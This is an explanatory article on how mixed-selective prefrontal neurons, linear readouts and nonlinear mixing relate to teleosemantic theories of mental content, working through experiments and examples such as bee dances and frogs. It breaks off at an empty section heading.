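# Readout-relative content: how downstream use fixes what mixed-selective neurons represent

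## What are mixed-selective neurons, linear readouts and consumers?

Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that supports planning and decision-making, respond to several unrelated things. A single neuron there may fire faster both when a monkey sees red dots and when it sees dots drifting to the right. The neuron's output may reach several other parts of the brain, each of which combines it with the activity of other neurons in its own way. Neuroscientists routinely describe activity like this as representing something in the world, but it is hard to say what this neuron represents. It could represent colour, motion, or a mixture of the two, or it could represent colour for one of its targets and motion for another.

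A family of philosophical theories called teleosemantics seems to lead to the last possibility. These theories explain what a signal represents by the biological or learned functions of the systems that make or use it. If a signal's use determines what it represents, and two targets use one neuron's firing for different jobs, the same firing may represent two different things.

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained two macaques to watch a display of moving coloured dots. On some trials the monkeys judged which way the dots were moving, and on others which colour was more common. A cue at the point where they fixed their gaze indicated which task applied, and they answered with an eye movement to one of two targets. The team analysed 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals (the combined activity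 of several nearby cells) from in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps to control eye movements. The activity of a typical neuron depended on motion, colour, the current task and the monkey's coming choice. Some units reflected only one of these, but they lay on a continuum with the others rather than forming a separate class.

Recordings of this kind do not show where a neuron's output goes. Anatomists find this out by tracing axons, the fibres that carry the output. The review *Cortical white matter* notes that many neurons branch to multiple targets, and that most cortical neurons also branch extensively nearby. *High-throughput mapping of single-neuron projection and molecular features by retrograde barcoded labeling* followed projections from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to five downstream targets. It found that some neurons project to only one of these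 targets and others branch to several, including a group that reaches both the dorsomedial striatum and the lateral hypothalamus. CEBSIT's *Single-neuron projectomes of macaque prefrontal cortex reveal primate-specific connectivity principle* (2025), an account by a brain science institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes the tracing of 2,231 single macaque neurons, which fell into 32 projection types. These neurons had fewer side branches than mouse neurons and a narrower range of targets. The neuron in the opening example is a composite, because none of these studies both recorded a cell's mixed responses and traced its branches. Still, even a neuron with a single distant target can contact many cells there and more nearby, and these cells need not all use its activity in the same way.

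### Tuning and selectivity

A neuron communicates mainly by brief electrical pulses called spikes, and its firing rate is the number of spikes per second. Its tuning is how that rate changes with some variable, such as the direction of motion. *Neural population coding* (Panzeri, Macke and colleagues, 2015) describes the simplest kind of code as one in which the rate goes up for the neuron's preferred stimuli and down for others.

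*Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) sorts neurons by how many variables their firing depends on. A neuron with pure selectivity responds to one variable, while a neuron with mixed selectivity responds to two or more statistically independent variables. The mixing is linear if the firing rate equals a weighted sum of the responses to each variable, and nonlinear otherwise. The table gives invented firing rates for four neurons. C is 1 for red dots and 0 for green, and M is 1 for rightward motion and 0 for leftward.

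| Display | Neuron 1: pure, colour | Neuron 2: pure, motion | Neuron 3: linear mixed | Neuron 4: nonlinear mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, leftward | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Green, rightward | 5 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Red, leftward | 25 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Red, rightward | 25 | 15 | 35 | 35 |
| Formula | 5 + 20C | 5 + 10M | 5 + 20C + 10M | 5 + 30CM |

In neuron 3, a switch from leftward to rightward motion adds 10 spikes per second whatever the colour. In neuron 4, the same switch adds 30 when the dots are red and nothing when they are green, so the formula needs the product of C and M. Researchers test for this with regression. They predict a neuron's firing rate from the separate variables, then add products of variables and check whether this improves their predictions for data they held back. Nonlinear mixing lets simple downstream circuits pick out many more combinations of conditions. Some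 papers, including *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues, 2022), use "mixed selectivity" for the nonlinear kind alone.

One argument for expecting neurons to mix variables is that there are too few of them for each to specialize. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) point out that training a monkey on a single demanding task engages around 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal cells. If each cell could serve only one task, two or three tasks would occupy the whole prefrontal cortex.

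Whether a neuron counts as mixed depends partly on the list of variables the researcher starts with. Tye and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds both to written praise in an email and to spoken praise. If written and spoken praise are treated as two variables, its selectivity is mixed. If its firing follows the total amount of praise, one can equally well call it purely selective for praise, and Tye and colleagues accept both descriptions. Vaccari and colleagues add that an apparently pure neuron may be a mixed one that nobody has tested with enough variables. Colour and motion are harder to redescribe as a single variable than the two kinds of praise, because Mante and colleagues set the strength of the two signals at random on each trial and the monkeys had to answer about one while disregarding the other.

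### Population states and linear readouts

A downstream cell receives input from many neurons, so the firing of one of them rarely determines what the cell does. The population state is the list of firing rates of a group of neurons at one moment, r = (r₁, r₂, …, rₙ), or equivalently a point in a space with one axis per neuron. For the four neurons in the table, a red display moving right gives the point (25, 15, 35, 35). Researchers often reconstruct such points, as Mante and colleagues did by recording most of their units in separate sessions and then combining the average responses. The definition also leaves out the exact timing of spikes, which, according to Panzeri and colleagues, carries some sensory information that firing rates do not.

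A linear readout turns a population state into a single number:

y = w·r + b = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ + b

Each weight w sets how much one neuron's firing counts and in which direction, and b shifts the total so that one can compare y with zero. Tye and colleagues treat a downstream neuron the same way, as a cell that adds up its weighted inputs and becomes active if the sum passes a threshold. In a brain, the weight w₃ stands for the strength of the synapse (the junction between two neurons) from neuron 3 onto the target. A strong excitatory synapse corresponds to a large positive weight and a missing synapse to a weight of zero. A negative weight means inhibition, which for a long-range cortical connection usually requires an inhibitory cell in between. Learning changes the weights by strengthening useful synapses and weakening or removing others.

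The neurons in the table could project to two targets. The first target computes y = r₃ − r₁ − 5. Neuron 1 follows colour alone, so subtracting its rate removes the colour part of neuron 3's response, and y is +5 for both rightward displays and −5 for both leftward ones. The second target computes y = r₃ − r₂ − 10, which removes the motion part instead and gives +10 for red and −10 for green. Neuron 3 has a weight of +1 in both sums, but it helps the first target separate right from left and the second separate red from green. This difference comes entirely from the neurons that each target combines it with.

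"Readout" can mean the sum that a real target computes or a sum that a researcher fits to recordings. Mante and colleagues used regression to find separate directions in the space of population states for choice, motion, colour and task. In one monkey all four signals were clearly separate, while in the other the colour and choice signals largely coincided. A result like this shows that a suitable set of weights could recover the motion signal, but not that any part of the monkey's brain has synapses with those weights.

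### Content, vehicle and error

The content of a state is what the state represents, and it determines when the state is correct or mistaken. For example, a belief that today is sunny is true on sunny days and false on others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains. The vehicle is the physical state that has the content, such as one neuron's firing rate or a pattern across many neurons. In an example from an earlier version of that entry, someone sees a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The vehicle is some state of that person's brain, and its content is *cat*, so the state misrepresents the newspaper. Most philosophers in this debate hold that a state that cannot misrepresent does not represent at all.

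Correlations are not enough to fix what a neuron represents. If a neuron represented whatever its firing correlates with, it could never misrepresent anything. Neuron 3's firing rises with redness and with rightward motion, so on this proposal it represents both, and nothing in the correlations favours one over the other. When it fires strongly for red dots moving left, the firing is correct, because red is one of the things it represents. If an experimenter then drives the neuron with an electric current in front of a green display moving left, the current becomes another cause of the firing, and the content grows to "red, or rightward, or current". Any apparent mistake can be added to the content in this way, so it no longer counts as a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in such contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Joan,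 whose belief that a cat is present was caused on one occasion by a small fox. If the belief represents whatever causes it, it was about cats or small foxes all along, and Joan made no error.

Refining the notion of correlation does not help much. The philosopher Fred Dretske defined a strict relation, indication, on which a state indicates a condition only if the condition is certain to hold given the state and suitable background circumstances. A state cannot indicate something false, so indication alone does not allow for error, and Dretske later added biological function to his account. The philosopher Nicholas Shea uses a looser relation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* set out: a state p carries information about a condition q whenever P(q|p) ≠ P(q), that is, whenever the state makes the condition more or less probable.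 By that measure, a prefrontal neuron carries information about colour, motion, the current task, the coming choice and anything else correlated with them, which leaves too many candidates for its content.

### Producers and consumers

Teleosemantic theories add a fact about what the signal is for. The standard example is the vervet monkey, which runs into a tree when it hears a leopard alarm, looks up at an eagle alarm and looks down at a snake alarm. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, uses the philosopher Ruth Millikan's terms, in which the monkey that calls is the producer and the monkey that hears the call and responds is the consumer. On Papineau's account the consumer's response settles the content, so a call means *eagle* because the behaviour it prompts is appropriate when an eagle is near. Callers may also give the call for fast-moving clouds and low-flying aeroplanes, but it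 still means *eagle*, so those calls are false alarms. Papineau supposes, for the sake of argument and not as a claim about vervets, that most eagle calls are false alarms. They would still mean *eagle*, because missing an eagle can be fatal, while looking up needlessly does little harm.

The producer and the consumer can also be parts of one animal. Papineau suggests that a vervet's visual system produces brain states that its motor control system consumes, and that these states represent leopards, eagles and snakes for the same reason the calls do. A consumer in this sense must have a function in the animal, so not every readout is one. The sum that a researcher fits to recorded data has no such function, but a brain area is at least a candidate if learning changed its synapses because the result guided the animal's eye movements well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that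 critics doubt whether a model of senders and receivers suits anything as complex as a vertebrate brain, where most areas both send and receive.

### The thesis and its weaker rival

Millikan's theory allows a representation to have several consumers, as a neuron with several targets might. The thesis examined here is that content is a relation between a state, a consumer and a condition. A complete claim about content would then have the form "state S represents condition C for consumer K". "S represents C" would be incomplete, just as "the shop is to the left" is incomplete without saying from where. If the thesis is true, the same state can represent different conditions for different consumers.

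The claim that content is relative to a readout is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that a state has one content, which different consumers use differently. For example, two vervets might hear the same eagle call, one in a treetop and one on the ground. The first drops to a lower branch and the second looks up. Both responses suit the presence of an eagle, and if there is no eagle, the call is false for both vervets. Describing this case doesn't require a new theory of content.

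The two claims differ in how they treat error. Suppose that the dots are red and moving left, and that random noise raises neuron 3's firing from 25 spikes per second to 35, while neurons 1 and 2 fire as usual. The first target now computes 35 − 25 − 5 = 5, the value for rightward motion, which is wrong. The second computes 35 − 5 − 10 = 20, which is on the correct side for red. According to the thesis, neuron 3's firing can be incorrect relative to the first target and correct relative to the second at the same time. A defender of the weaker claim can answer that neuron 3 has a single mixed content, some weighted total of redness and rightward motion, and that its firing is false on this trial, even though the error happens not to disrupt the second target's task. It is also unclear what the vehicle is, because the first target reads neurons 3 and 1 together and the second reads neurons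 3 and 2. If the vehicles are those pairs and neuron 3 is only a shared part of them, then each vehicle can have one ordinary content, and the example does not support the thesis.

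## How does nonlinear mixing let many readouts use the same neurons?

In the colour and motion example, neuron 3 is a linear mixture, and each target has to subtract another neuron's firing to get anything useful from it. Its rate always equals r₁ + r₂ − 5, so any readout that includes neuron 3 could get the same result from neurons 1 and 2 alone. With nonlinear mixtures, a weighted sum can pick out combinations of conditions that no weighted sum of the separate variables can.

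### A code with three neurons

Let a be 1 for red dots and 0 for green, and let b be 1 for rightward motion and 0 for leftward. One neuron fires at rate a and another at rate b, in convenient units. There are four possible displays, and a yes/no classification assigns an answer to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 classifications, including "red", "red and rightward" and "always yes". A linear readout computes y = w₁a + w₂b + t, where t is the constant shift, and its output is yes if y is above zero.

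With these two neurons, linear readouts can carry out 14 of the 16. The exceptions are exclusive-or (XOR), which is yes when exactly one of a and b is 1, and its opposite. XOR would need all of the following:

- green, leftward: t < 0
- red, leftward: w₁ + t > 0
- green, rightward: w₂ + t > 0
- red, rightward: w₁ + w₂ + t < 0

Adding the two middle inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2t > 0, while adding the outer two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2t < 0, so no weights satisfy all four. Geometrically, the four population states are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

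A third neuron that fires at rate ab, like neuron 4 in the earlier table, removes the obstacle.

| Display | a | b | ab | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, leftward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green, rightward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red, leftward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red, rightward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With t = −0.5, the last column gives XOR. The extra neuron lifts one corner of the square out of its plane, so a flat surface can separate any two groups of corners. The sum produces any chosen outputs y₀₀, y₀₁, y₁₀ and y₁₁ (the subscripts are the values of a and b) when t = y₀₀, w₁ = y₁₀ − y₀₀, w₂ = y₀₁ − y₀₀ and w₃ = y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀. A readout can therefore make all 16 classifications. The ab neuron's weight is +1 for "red and rightward", −1 for "red or rightward or both" (a + b − ab), −2 for XOR and 0 for "red". These differing weights do not settle what the neuron itself represents.

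Animals can learn tasks with this structure. Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023), in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, trained mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze. A mouse first saw a black or white cue. After a delay, it saw black walls on one side and white walls on the other, and had to turn towards the remembered colour. It needed both the remembered cue and the current view to choose the correct turn. The team found neurons that mixed the two across most of the posterior cortex, most densely in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation and spatial memory.

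A target can also compute XOR from purely selective neurons if it applies a nonlinearity of its own. For example, a cell that fires only when a + b exceeds 1.5 computes ab. The multiplication has to happen somewhere, but doing it upstream lets many simple targets share the result.

### From four conditions to many

Suppose each of c conditions has its own population state. The states are affinely independent if none is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1. Three points are affinely independent if they do not lie on one line, and four if they do not lie in one plane. The corners of the square are not affinely independent, because (1, 1) = (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (0, 0). If the states are affinely independent, some choice of weights and a shift produces any given list of c outputs, so linear readouts can carry out all 2ᶜ classifications. If they are not, then by Radon's theorem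 there is at least one classification that no linear readout can carry out.

The dimensionality of a set of population states is the number of independent directions in which they differ. It is 2 for the square and 3 for the code with the ab neuron, and it can't exceed c − 1. (Some papers measure from the origin instead, which makes the maximum c.) Dimensionality can be much lower than the number of neurons. For example, the states of a thousand neurons that each fire at some weighted sum of a and b still have a dimensionality of 2.

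Without nonlinear mixing, the share of classifications that linear readouts can carry out drops quickly as variables are added. Three binary variables give eight states, and linear readouts can carry out 104 of the 256 ways to sort those states into two classes. With four variables, they can carry out 1,882 of 65,536. Nonlinear mixing can make the others possible, and it need not be designed for any particular task. In reservoir computing, which Zhang and Vargas (2023) review in *A Survey on Reservoir Computing and Its Interdisciplinary Applications*, engineers connect artificial neurons at random, leave those connections fixed and train only a linear readout. They can use the same network for another task by training another readout.

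### Dimensionality in the prefrontal cortex

The best-known evidence that the brain has such a code comes from Rigotti, Barak, Warden and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*. They analysed 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys saw two objects in sequence and, after a delay, did one of two tasks. In the recognition task they judged whether a new sequence matched the old one, and in the recall task they looked at the two objects in the order they had appeared. The 12 possible sequences and two tasks made 24 conditions, which allow 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, binary classifications.

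In one analysis, the team removed pure selectivity for a variable such as task type by altering the data so that each neuron's average rate was the same for both values. They could still decode the variable from the population. A single weighted sum of neurons cannot do this perfectly, because its average is also the same for both values. A decoder has to distinguish particular combinations, such as one sequence in the recall task from the same sequence in the recognition task, and then pool the answers.

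Rigotti and colleagues estimated dimensionality from the number of classifications a linear decoder could carry out. The recorded population allowed far more classifications than purely selective neurons would. On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, dimensionality fell because the nonlinear part of the mixing was reduced, although the objects' identity could still be decoded.

This links the format of prefrontal activity to behaviour, and it counts against the idea that nonlinear mixing is a by-product with no bearing on performance. It is weaker evidence that downstream areas use the mixing, because a lapse of attention could lower dimensionality and also cause the mistake by some other route. The measure covers millions of classifications, almost all of them irrelevant to the task, so a fall in it does not identify which one a downstream area needed, or whether any area was computing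 it. The maze experiment is more specific. Kira and colleagues examined neurons that mix the remembered cue with the current view, the combination the mice needed, and found that their activity was more informative before correct choices than before errors. However, they measured the neurons that carry the combination, not the cells that would have to read it.

### The costs of high dimensionality

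A readout often has to handle conditions it was not trained on, and nonlinear mixing can make this harder. If the third neuron fires at rate k·ab, then k sets the strength of the mixing, and any k above zero allows all 16 classifications. A decoder trained to tell red from green on rightward displays only has two training states, (0, 1, 0) for green and (1, 1, k) for red. A boundary halfway between them gives the three neurons weights of 1, 0 and k, with a threshold of (1 + k²)/2. On leftward displays, green gives a total of 0, which is below the threshold, as it should be. Red gives 1, which is above the threshold only if k is less than 1. When k is greater than 1, the decoder misclassifies a red leftward display as green.

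Weak mixing can also make a classification too unreliable to use, even when it is possible in principle. The XOR readout must give the third neuron a weight of −2/k. If each neuron's rate varies independently with standard deviation σ, the readout's total has standard deviation σ√(2 + 4/k²). That is about 2.4σ when k is 1 and 4.2σ when k is 0.5, while the gap between "yes" and "no" stays at 1. A readout of colour alone has a standard deviation of only σ.

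Linear mixing also uses extra energy. Firing rates cannot go below zero, so a neuron that mixes two independent variables needs a baseline high enough to keep its rate from going negative when both variables lower it the most. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that among linear codes with nonnegative rates and a fixed total variance, the codes that use the least energy are those in which each neuron responds to at most one variable.

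The example with k suggests a compromise: mixing that is strong enough to allow many classifications but too weak to prevent generalisation. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, looked for this compromise in two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it, and correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct responses and rewards changed for all four images at once, without warning. After experiencing the change on one or more images, the monkeys did better than chance on images they had not yet seen under the new rules, so they had evidently learned that there were two contexts.

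Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to split these into two groups of four. The team recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas. For each split, they measured ordinary decoding accuracy and the accuracy of a decoder on conditions left out of its training. They called the average of the first score over all 35 splits shattering dimensionality. They called a variable abstract if its second score was better than randomly placed population states would give.

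In the interval before each image appeared, most of the 35 splits of the previous trial's conditions were decodable. Average accuracy was between 0.70 and 0.75 in the three areas, where chance is 0.5, which is higher than a code without nonlinear mixing would allow. Very few variables were abstract, however. Context and reward were abstract in all three areas, but the monkey's action was abstract only in the two prefrontal areas, although it was also decodable in the hippocampus. Even a variable that can be decoded accurately may not be abstract. After the image appeared, decoders could read context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but they failed to generalise to conditions left out of training.

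Before errors, generalisation for context was worse in all three areas, while the drop in ordinary decoding accuracy was not statistically significant. These results do not show that only the abstract format suffered. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the average drops were nearly the same, 0.069 for generalisation and 0.063 for ordinary decoding, but the estimate for ordinary decoding was about three times as uncertain.

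### How learning changes the code

If high dimensionality helps an animal find out which combinations matter, it may become less useful once the animal knows. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* by recording from two macaques, starting with the first session of a new task. The monkeys saw a blue or green colour, then a square or a diamond, and reward depended on the XOR of colour and shape. They only had to keep their eyes on a fixed point. On trials that would bring no reward, they increasingly looked away early as they learned.

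The team recorded 376 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex and divided the sessions into four stages. In the first stage, the neurons' responses to colour, shape and their XOR were mixed at random, and all three were decodable. By the last stage, decoding had worsened for colour, shape and the shape's width (which never mattered for reward), but not for XOR. Average decoding accuracy over all 35 splits of the eight conditions also fell.

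In the extreme version of this change, every neuron's firing rate would depend only on a + b − 2ab. The four population states would collapse into two, and linear readouts could carry out only 4 of the 16 classifications, namely XOR, its opposite, "always yes" and "always no". These neurons would count as nonlinearly mixed if we described them by colour and shape, but as pure if we described them by XOR. The monkeys' neurons moved towards this extreme without reaching it.

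Neurons that follow XOR in this task might simply reflect expected reward. A second experiment addressed this by adding a pink and khaki pair of colours that followed the same rule, and by analysing activity before the shape appeared, when the monkeys could not yet predict the outcome. Early in learning, a neuron's preference between blue and green did not predict its preference between the corresponding new colours. After learning, it did (the correlation rose from −0.15 to 0.37), and a decoder trained on one pair of colours worked well on the other.

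These results seem to conflict with those of Rigotti and colleagues, who found that dimensionality was high in trained monkeys and dropped when they made errors. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that training explains the difference. Their monkeys were given the whole task at once, and one feature was never relevant. In other studies, monkeys often learn a task in parts, or the same information is relevant in some blocks and irrelevant in others. Such training could lead the prefrontal cortex to retain information it does not currently need. Task demands can also change within a trial. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, Viswanathan, Stein and Nieder (2024) had monkeys judge whether two displays contained the same number of dots. Prefrontal neurons first carried detailed information about the numbers and their order, and later a low-dimensional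 signal for "same" or "different" that did not depend on which numbers the monkey had seen.

### Mixing for reliability

Nonlinear mixing may also exist because it makes responses more robust to noise, a reason that has little to do with flexible readouts. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, compared codes by how easily noise turns the response to one stimulus into the response to another. Take two shapes in two colours. A pure code has one neuron for each shape and one for each colour, so two of its four neurons fire for any stimulus. A fully mixed code has one neuron for each combination, so only one fires. In both codes, changing the colour switches one neuron off and another on, so the responses are equally far apart, but the mixed code uses half as much energy. If it uses the same amount, its responses are √2 times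 as far apart.

In general, if stimuli have K features and each neuron responds to a combination of O of them, the squared distance between the closest responses, divided by the energy, is 2O/K. More mixing always improves this ratio, and Johnston and colleagues found that in many cases it cut decoding errors by orders of magnitude for the same number of spikes. However, mixing requires more neurons. Two features with ten values each need 20 neurons in the pure code and 100 in the mixed one. The result doesn't contradict the energy theorem of Whittington and colleagues, because that theorem concerns linear codes.

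Johnston and colleagues also present experimental evidence that nonlinear mixing occurs even where it enables no linear decoding useful for the animal's behaviour. A neuron's response to a combination is therefore not good evidence that some target needs information about that combination. The target may need only the colour, and the mixing may protect the colour signal from noise.

### Possible and actual readouts

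Nearly all of these results concern possible readouts, the weighted sums that an experimenter could fit to recordings. A readout is actual only if some target has synapses with roughly those weights and the resulting sum affects what the target does. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* likewise points out that a brain need not decode all the information its neurons encode.

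*The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) describes a population by one table of its activity in each condition and another of its input and output weights. The activity table determines which readouts are possible, but only the output weights determine which of these are actual, and experimenters typically do not have access to those weights. Adding the ab neuron raises the number of possible classifications from 14 to 16, but this changes nothing for a target not connected to that neuron. Learning can later turn a possible readout into an actual one by changing the target's synapses, and a high-dimensional population makes this easier.

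Consumer-based theories of content count only actual readouts, because a consumer must have a function in the animal. If possible readouts also counted, a population with 24 affinely independent states would have millions of contents, most of them for arbitrary groupings that no animal has ever needed.

In an artificial network the output weights are known, so one can compare the readouts the network uses with those a decoder can find. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. There are 35 ways to divide the eight digits into two groups of four, and a linear decoder could read all of them from the last hidden layer with high accuracy. The network had output weights for only two of these divisions, and nothing in it used the other 33.

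## How do consumer-based theories decide what a signal represents?

Defenders of consumer-based theories ask why a target has the synapses that read out a signal, because an actual readout alone does not determine what the signal represents. If the target kept those synapses because its output helped the animal, the circumstances in which that output helped are candidates for what the signal represents.

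### Content from past success

Millikan's theory starts from an item's function, which she defines as whatever earlier items of its type did that explains why the type survived or spread. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped their owners by pumping it, and a damaged heart keeps this function even if it cannot pump. Learning can also create functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Justin Garson's proposal that keeping some items and losing others counts as selection even if nothing is copied. If so, synapses could acquire functions when the brain keeps them and prunes their rivals.

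One can then work out a signal's content in four steps:

1. Find a producer that makes the signal and a consumer that responds to it, where selection or learning has fitted the two to work together.
2. Identify the consumer's function.
3. Look at the past occasions on which such consumers performed this function in the way that explains why they still exist. Millikan calls this the Normal way, with a capital N, because it may be rare. Few sperm ever fertilise an egg.
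4. Ask what had to be the case, when the signal occurred, for the consumer's response to work on those occasions. That condition is the content.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) works through one of Millikan's favourite examples, the honeybee's dance. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances. The direction of the dance correlates with the direction of the nectar, and the time spent waggling with its distance. Other bees watch and fly off accordingly. Suppose that two seconds of vertical waggling sends them 400 metres towards the sun. Their response has the function of obtaining nectar, and past flights of this kind succeeded because there was nectar 400 metres away in that direction. The dance therefore represents nectar at that spot.

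A bee's dance is false if there is no nectar at the location it indicates. The dancer may have waggled for too long, or a gardener may have cut the flowers after she left, in which case she did nothing wrong. If the nectar is there but a gust of wind carries the other bees off course, the dance is true even though the flight fails. If there is no nectar there but the bees come across another patch on the way, the flight succeeds by luck and the dance is still false. Past success determines what would make a dance true, but the outcome of a single flight doesn't settle whether that dance was true.

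The bees' flights also needed oxygen and gravity, which nobody thinks the dance represents. Several interpreters defend Millikan by answering that only conditions specific to the signal count, and gravity is the same whether or not a bee dances. The dances also form a system in which longer waggling goes with greater distance, and selection favoured following this rule, so a dance can have a definite content even if no bee has performed that exact dance before.

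The frog is a more disputed example. A frog flicks its tongue at small, dark, moving things, and the motor mechanisms that catch prey are the consumer of its visual signal. These mechanisms feed the frog only if the thing is edible, so on Millikan's theory the signal represents frog food, not a fly or a small, dark, moving thing. Critics object that the same reasoning leads to absurdly specific contents. An infected fly does not benefit the frog, and neither does a healthy one if a crow is nearby, so perhaps the signal represents uninfected food with no crow nearby. Millikan replies that the signal could have this content only if the frog's visual system had the function of producing signals that match that condition. She argues that it has no such function, because nothing that reaches the frog's eye carries the necessary information. Her reply gives the producer a role in determining content,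 and it is not clear how well this fits her original statements of the theory.

Papineau has a similar account with a different notion of success. Suppose a consumer whose biological purpose is to achieve an end E responds to a signal R with behaviour B. R then represents the condition C that ensures B achieves E. For Millikan, success ultimately means survival and reproduction, but Papineau's E can be much more immediate. The heart's specific function is to pump blood rather than to circulate oxygen, because the heart may still be doing its job if the lungs fail. Similarly, a state that guides a thirsty animal to water is correct if the water is there, even if the animal's stomach is too damaged for the water to help. For creatures with beliefs and desires, Papineau begins with the desire, whose content is the effect it has the purpose of producing. A belief's content is roughly the condition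 that guarantees acting on the belief will satisfy the desire.

Immediate ends are useful in describing the brain because few neurons act directly on muscles. In one of Papineau's examples, one part of the visual system detects edges and another uses its output to build representations of whole objects. The first part's signals represent edges because the second part treats them in ways that suit edges. The object signals likewise get their content from the mechanisms that use them. This chain must eventually reach behaviour, since Papineau explains interpretation as acting appropriately, not as forming another thought.

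### The dispute over inputs

Shea argued in 2007, developing a point by Peter Godfrey-Smith, that on Millikan's and Papineau's theories, "The bees found nectar because the dance was true" explains very little. Marc Artiga, who defends the standard theory in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, reconstructs the argument as follows. These theories define truth in terms of success, since a true signal is one that occurs in the condition that made its consumer succeed. Explaining success by truth is then like explaining that a pill puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. But true representations do help to explain success, so the theories must be missing something.

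Shea's remedy was to add a condition on the signal's input. For R to represent C, R must also carry correlational information about C. This relation is stricter than the loose one described earlier, since R must raise the probability of C and do so for some common underlying reason. Carrying this information must also help explain, in evolutionary terms, why the system exists. The dance would then represent nectar partly because dances correlate with nectar, which one can establish without watching what the other bees do.

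Millikan replied that explaining success by truth requires no reference to natural information. She uses natural information to explain the input to simple representational systems, but she means what she calls locally recurrent information, not Shea's correlational kind. She and Shea agree that citing a true representation rules out some other causes of success, but they disagree about how much this explains.

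Artiga argues that content depends only on past successes, so today's success is not part of the definition. Shea had anticipated this defence and thought that defining content by past successes made the explanation no more substantial. Artiga has a better reply for new dances. Earlier dances establish the rule that links dances to places, so whether a new dance fits the rule is a further fact about it, and that fact helps explain why the bees find food.

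He also criticises the remedy. True and false dances of the same type carry the same correlational information, so this information cannot explain why one flight succeeded and another failed. A false dance of a new type would have no content, because dances of that type have never correlated with nectar. Shea could avoid this second problem by applying the input condition to the system of dances as a whole, but his 2007 definition applies it to each signal.

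The input condition rules out only contents that a neuron carries no information about, so it would do little to settle what a mixed-selective neuron represents. Neuron 3 in the earlier example carries information about both colour and motion, so a target that used it to detect either would meet the condition.

### Content without a consumer

On Karen Neander's theory, what a signal represents depends on the system that produces it. A sensory system has what she calls a response function if selection favoured it for entering a certain state in response to a certain cause. The state represents the cause that the system has the function of responding to. A frog's visual system can respond to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured it for responding to nutrition. The frog's signal therefore represents something small, dark and moving, and a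 frog that snaps at an inedible pellet of the right size makes no error. A frog with a damaged thalamus may try to catch an experimenter's hand, which is an error on Neander's theory.

Light reflected from the fly also causes the signal, so Neander must explain why the signal does not represent the light. She answers that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

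Paul Pietroski invented a case about which the two approaches disagree. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or red flowers. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory the state represents the absence of snorf, while on Neander's it represents red. If someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, these kimu will run towards it. Their state is then false on Millikan's theory and true on Neander's.

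An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Millikan's general argument against theories of content that leave out use. The argument starts from the premise that something is a representation only if a system uses it as one. If use made it a representation but something else determined its content, it could be a representation and yet represent nothing. But the argument does not rule out a mixed theory, on which a representation must have both a suitable history of production, which supplies its content, and a suitable use. On such a theory, every representation has content.

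Shea's 2018 theory, varitel semantics, does not require a dedicated consumer. It applies to systems that produce some outcome robustly, which means in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers when either the temperature or the light changes just about qualifies, though one that responds only to temperature does not. Natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival must have stabilised the outcome. The system must also produce it through internal components that have useful relations to the world, such as correlations. What the components represent depends on which of these relations explain how the system produces the outcome.

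Shea gives up consumers for two reasons. Behaviour usually depends on many interacting representations, and there may be no identifiable part of the brain that takes them all as input and produces behaviour. If each layer of processing is instead treated as the consumer of the layer below, most consumers produce only further representations, and it is unclear how to say what counts as success for them without already assuming contents. Brain circuits also have feedback, sideways connections and shortcuts, so they often do not divide into layers. Shea does not regard this as a decisive argument against consumers. Papineau's chain from edges to objects is meant to answer the worry about success, but it works best where processing runs in one direction.

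### What can be a consumer?

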